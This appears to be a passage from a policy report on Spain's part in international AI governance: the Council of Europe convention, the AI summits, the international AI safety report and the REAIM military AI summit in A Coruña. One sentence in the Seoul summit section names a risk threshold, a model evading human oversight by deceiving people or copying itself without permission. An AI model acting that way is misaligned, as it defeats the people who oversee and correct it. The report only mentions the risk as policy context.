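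If the Union fails to get 27 votes, the ministers' decision calls on the Commission to propose that member states be allowed to join alongside the Union. This is the most plausible way for Spain to become a party, but it is not guaranteed. In 2024 the Commission said only that it would consider "other appropriate courses of action" and insisted on its right to decide what to propose. France said in advance that it would watch closely whether the Commission followed the agreed steps, and Italy later said the same.

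If the EU gets its 27 votes, the Commission will cast them. The Commission will invite each member state to send one representative with the EU delegation, and has to coordinate positions with governments beforehand. Spain would therefore express its views mainly in Brussels, before the Conference meets.

### What Spain argued in the negotiation

The public record contains very little about Spain's role in the Council of Europe treaty talks. In November 2022 the EU member states authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union and agreed to support its negotiator. The talks ended on 17 May 2024. Spain had its own delegates there, but the main EU position on private companies was the Commission's.

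Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2023, when the drafting of the treaty was well advanced. It sent six delegates to the October session and seven to the December session, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for each. Mario Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law at the Complutense University of Madrid, headed both lists. The others included an official from the data protection agency and two from the Interior Ministry's security department. An official from Artigas's department joined them in December, but Artigas is on neither list.

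Neither document records what anyone said. The presence of two security officials suggests that the Interior Ministry cared about the national security exemption, but does not show what the ministry wanted. The presidency normally chairs the meetings where EU governments agree on common positions, so Spain probably had some influence over the EU's position. Nothing published shows whether Spain pushed for strict rules on companies or was ready to accept the American approach.

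Twenty-four governments approved the signature in August 2024 and three abstained, but the notice does not name the three. All 27, including Spain, voted in July 2025 to seek the European Parliament's consent. Spain attached no statement to either vote, so it did not publicly join Portugal and Italy in claiming shared competence.

### A Spanish reading, and a conference in Madrid

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, has written the fullest Spanish commentary on the convention. He describes it as the "lyric" to the AI Act's "prose". In his account, the AI Act sets precise duties for suppliers and users of AI systems, while the convention turns ethical principles into law and leaves courts and legislators to draw rules from them. He accepts that EU law already protects most of what the convention covers, usually in more detail.

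But Cotino Hueso identifies several things the convention could add. The main one is a duty to assess risks that is not limited to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, as most of the AI Act's obligations are. He also values the right to documents needed for a complaint and the convention's partial coverage of national security. He was reading the December 2023 draft. The adopted text keeps the risk assessment duty and the right to documents, but the national security point is much weaker because parties need not apply the convention to national security at all.

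His strongest claim is that the convention would have almost constitutional weight in Spain, because Article 10.2 of the Spanish constitution requires courts to interpret constitutional rights in line with the human rights treaties that Spain has ratified. That argument assumes that Spain ratifies the convention. With only the EU as a party, Spanish judges can still use the convention as part of EU law, but Article 10.2 does not give it the same force.

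He also argues that AESIA, Spain's national agency for supervising AI, was not independent enough under its 2023 statute to meet the standard in either the draft convention or the AI Act. The final convention keeps the requirement of independent and impartial supervision, so his criticism is still relevant if the statute has not changed.

The Council of Europe's AI committee and the Complutense University, where Hernández Ramos teaches, organised a conference in Madrid on 5 September 2025, the treaty's first anniversary. The Spanish government was not among the organisers. According to the Council of Europe's *Madrid conference marks the first anniversary of the opening of AI treaty* (2025), academics and members of the committee's bureau discussed the treaty's design, its negotiation and the prospects for putting it into practice.

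### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's AI Principles are a recommendation to governments, not a treaty, so the problem of who may join does not arise in the same way. Spain, a founding member of the organisation, adhered to them in its own name when the OECD adopted them in May 2019. Under the principles, AI should respect human rights and be transparent and secure, and someone should be accountable for it.

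The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, after general-purpose AI had become widespread, and Spain again adhered to them. The new version gives more attention to misinformation and to ways of overriding, repairing or switching off a system that behaves dangerously. The OECD's non-binding texts can also influence binding law. The organisation had already updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and Cotino Hueso notes that the drafters of the Council of Europe treaty and the AI Act were converging on the same one.

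Spain also hosted a meeting of the OECD's digital ministers in Gran Canaria in December 2022. The meeting's best-known result was a declaration on protecting privacy when police and intelligence services obtain personal data from companies. It concerns AI only indirectly, in that such data can feed AI systems.

Spain joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in December 2020, six months after its launch. Experts nominated by governments worked in the group on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to merge it with the OECD's work on AI, keeping the GPAI name and putting the members of both on an equal footing. Countries outside the OECD, such as India, gained most from the merger. Spain already belonged to both, so it gained no additional seat but had one forum to attend instead of two.

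### The declaration with Latin America

In November 2023, during its EU presidency, Spain promoted a declaration on AI rules with European and Latin American countries. Artigas chaired the closed session in Madrid where it was agreed, acting as a Spanish official and not in her UN role. The signatories were Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama, Uruguay, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia and Spain. The European Commission and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, took part in the session.

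The twelve governments promised to exchange regulatory practices and regularly discuss bringing their rules closer together, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023). They also wanted AI to work well in Spanish, Portuguese and other official EU languages, and encouraged test environments for start-ups. The European signatories were to share their experience of the AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

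Spain had more freedom here than in the treaty talks because the declaration set no common rules that could conflict with EU law. It also had less to offer, since only five of the EU's 27 members signed and Brazil, Latin America's largest country, did not. Of the seven Latin American and Caribbean signatories, only Uruguay has since signed the Framework Convention.

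## Spain at the AI summits and the military AI summit in A Coruña

Spain joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a statement on the dangers of the most advanced AI at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. This was two weeks before it agreed the declaration with Latin American governments in Madrid. Because the statement was not binding, the EU rule that kept Spain out of the Framework Convention did not prevent Spain from signing in its own name alongside the Union. Spain did so at all four summits, but it had no part in three texts that a smaller group of leaders adopted.

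### Which texts Spain joined

| Summit | Text | Spain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Leaders' session on safety testing | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Yes | Yes |
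| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley Declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories acknowledged that such AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, including tools for testing models. Each country could choose its own approach, so Spain did not have to change any law.

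On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, does not mention Spain. The same ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. In it they looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report. The identical lists suggest that Spain is missing because the hosts invited a fixed group built around the G7, not because it refused to sign.

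Spain did join the ministerial statement in Seoul a day later. In the statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on risk thresholds, the points at which a model would pose severe risks without precautions. A model might, for example, help a terrorist group obtain biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This plan is the most specific commitment Spain has made at an AI summit, but neither of the later declarations it signed sets a threshold.

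In Paris, governments gave more attention to access, sustainability and competition. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) included avoiding market concentration among its aims. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Spain signed in its own right and, according to the Council of the European Union, joined all other delegations in voting for the EU's separate endorsement on 6 February 2025.

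The New Delhi Declaration attracted far more support. By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Spain's endorsement did not commit it to any particular action. In the text published as the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to AI resources and a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

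Sánchez represented Spain in New Delhi. The official texts from the three earlier summits list governments but not their delegates. Artigas was still secretary of state during the Bletchley summit but had left office before the one in Seoul.

### The testing network and the International AI Safety Report

Spain is not itself a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. The network dates from November 2024 and consists of nine countries and the EU. According to the UK government, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The membership list that Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), gave after the network's meeting in Seoul still does not include Spain.

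Spain therefore takes part in the network only through the EU. European law does not require this, since France is also a member in its own right. Germany and Italy also take part only through the EU, even though their leaders signed the Seoul text calling for such a network. AESIA may be a poor fit anyway, because it enforces rules, while the network's members study how to measure what models can do.

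Spain has an adviser on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, leads the report. Spain nominated Nuria Oliver, director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, according to de Miguel's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Oliver was still the Spanish nominee in July 2025, when the British government last updated its *International AI Safety Report* list of advisers.

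The advisers share the findings in their own countries but do not control the text. Bengio (2026) writes in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that they gave "technical feedback only", and they do not endorse any policy. The report's warnings about AI are therefore not Spanish government positions.

Oliver is also the only independent board member of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, according to Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025). This is relevant to Cotino Hueso's criticism of the agency, since one independent member cannot outvote the rest.

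### How far Spain's emphasis moved

Between 2023 and 2026, Spanish ministers talked less about dangerous models and more about corporate power, language and children. In May 2025 the government convened its international advisory council on AI, a group of eleven experts. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025), they were to discuss technological sovereignty, algorithmic transparency, European regulation and competitiveness, with no separate item on frontier risk. La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Sánchez told the Scientific Panel that even the makers of the most powerful models did not believe the market alone could govern AI. The children's coalition followed in July.

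However, two of these concerns date back to the first summit. The Madrid declaration of November 2023 already dealt with language. A week after Bletchley, Nadia Calviño, then deputy prime minister, welcomed the summit but warned that the technological race was taking place "within the private sector" and between the great powers, ANSA (2023) reported. Spain did not drop frontier risk either, and Sánchez raised it again at the end of the April speech.

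Protecting children is the clearest addition. The rest of the change is partly due to the hosts, who write the first draft of a summit's agenda, so a government that signs each host's text will appear to change its priorities with each host. The Bletchley meeting was called a safety summit, whereas *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes New Delhi as a "decisive shift" towards spreading AI's benefits.

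### Why Spain hosted a military summit

On 4 and 5 February 2026, less than two weeks before the New Delhi meeting, Spain hosted a summit in A Coruña on military AI, a subject that states had excluded from resolution 79/325. It was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Military AI includes weapons that select targets, as well as software for intelligence, logistics, training and advice to commanders.

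A Coruña's city council proposed hosting the summit because it wanted the economic benefits and the publicity, according to the agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026), and the government backed the request. AESIA already had its headquarters there. The state agreed to contribute up to two million euros for the conference centre and an official meal, two thirds of what Spain had pledged to the UN's work on AI. The foreign, defence and digital ministries prepared the summit together.

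The government also had diplomatic aims. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Summit 2026* that it was time for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to put agreed principles into effect. In the agreement with the city, it added that the summit could prepare the ground for further deliberations, and possibly negotiations, in the UN General Assembly.

### What "Pathways to Action" asks of governments

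REAIM's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, is not legally binding. The states that endorsed it "invite" governments, companies, researchers and others to follow its recommendations.

The passage on responsibility is the firmest. States and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility for decisions, including failures to act, so a commander could not blame the software for an unlawful strike. Software that advises on decisions should support human judgement, not replace it.

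The document is less definite about how much a human must do. The "nature and degree" of human involvement should suit the operation, the task and the system, and allow for human limits such as fatigue. The phrase "human control" does not appear in the agreed text. Spain took a stronger position in its closing statement, calling for human responsibility and control "at all times", especially over the use of force, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026).

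Governments should encourage clear chains of command, so that an identifiable person answers for each operation that uses AI. They should keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct decisions, and consider digital forensics and reviews after each action. Each country could also appoint one official to coordinate the work, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

Under the recommendations on testing, governments would write testing requirements into their procurement rules and, where appropriate, certify systems against standards that match the risks. They would also limit each system to the uses it has been tested for. An army that had tested an image-recognition system for finding vehicles in a desert would have to test it again before using it in a city.

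The people who will use a system should help to develop and test it. Operators and their superiors should then learn what it can and cannot do, and have time to become familiar with it before they use it in operations. The drafters also anticipated that AI capabilities might advance faster than methods of checking them, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Governments left both terms out of the New Delhi Declaration two weeks later.

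The measures between countries are voluntary and mostly concern trust. Governments could share policies and methods of legal review, run joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and set up crisis communications in case an AI system caused an unintended escalation.

These steps are more practical than a statement of principles, and a defence ministry could use them as a checklist. But they contain no deadlines, no reporting duty and no way to find out whether anyone has followed them. Many begin with "consider" or "encourage", so a government could comply while doing very little.

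### Why support fell

By the end of the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the document (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The table compares this with the earlier summits, based on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
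|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The later figure comes from the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which names the 45 countries. The ten additions suggest that some delegations needed more time to get approval at home. But 45 is well below the total for Seoul, and 31 of the 45 are members of the Council of Europe. The list includes only four African and three Latin American countries.

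Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also points to these strains, including fears that the United States might annex Greenland. The strains may help explain the American decision, but they account less well for the other absences. Canada endorsed the document, as did Denmark and 21 other EU countries, although they were among the governments most exposed to the dispute.

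Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma". Every country might be safer if all of them accepted limits, but none wants to accept limits that its adversaries ignore. Spain's list of endorsing countries gives this some support. The only EU members missing from it are Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states, and four of those five border Russia. However, Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed the document.

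Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration within weeks of staying out of the one in A Coruña, which supports her explanation because it shows they were not refusing all joint statements on AI. The comparison is imperfect, since governments guard their freedom more closely in military matters. Still, if Afina is right, Spain lost support partly because it succeeded in making the policies more concrete.

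RSIS adds that the summit was originally due in the second half of 2025 and that governments lost momentum during the delay. It rejects the theory that states now prefer to discuss military AI at the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject, meant them to complement the summits.

### What the Global Commission wanted

The Dutch government had launched a Global Commission on REAIM in 2023 to advise on these questions. It published its report in September 2025 with five core recommendations. RSIS finds only two of them in the A Coruña document, respect for law and ethics and national policies that guarantee human responsibility. States left out the other three:

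- a binding agreement to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control;
- a permanent forum for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to help countries build their capacity.

HCSS (2026), the Dutch research centre that serves as the commission's secretariat, presents the outcome more favourably and calls the final text's reference to the commission's report a "direct contribution" to policy. The reference is weak evidence of influence, since the states only "take note" of the report and its recommendations.

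The missing nuclear clause is the most serious omission and the easiest to explain. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. Three of these states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, endorsed the A Coruña text, and Spain would probably have lost their support by insisting on the clause.

RSIS is a little harsh about the expert network, because the document proposes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could do some of the same work without a central body. The document offers no such substitute for the permanent forum. The states call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work, but the summit ended without any indication of whether there would be another or who would host it.

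### The route to the General Assembly

REAIM has no permanent forum, so it depends on other institutions to develop its ideas. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are ruled out, but two other UN processes are available. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, and its current task is to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument to regulate them. A second process, in the General Assembly, covers military AI more broadly. Resolution 80/58, adopted in 2025, provided for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

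Spain hoped its summit would feed into the second process and perhaps lead to negotiations. The endorsing states did not adopt that aim. They described REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce" parallel efforts, and did not ask the Assembly to negotiate anything. An informal exchange also cannot adopt rules.

UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that REAIM had reached an "inflection point" and that work on military AI needed more coherence as the UN processes grew (UNIDIR, 2026). The General Assembly is a second chance to win over the roughly 40 states that attended the summit but did not endorse its text. But the United States, China and Russia also take part there, and Spain would need their cooperation for any rules to cover the largest military powers.
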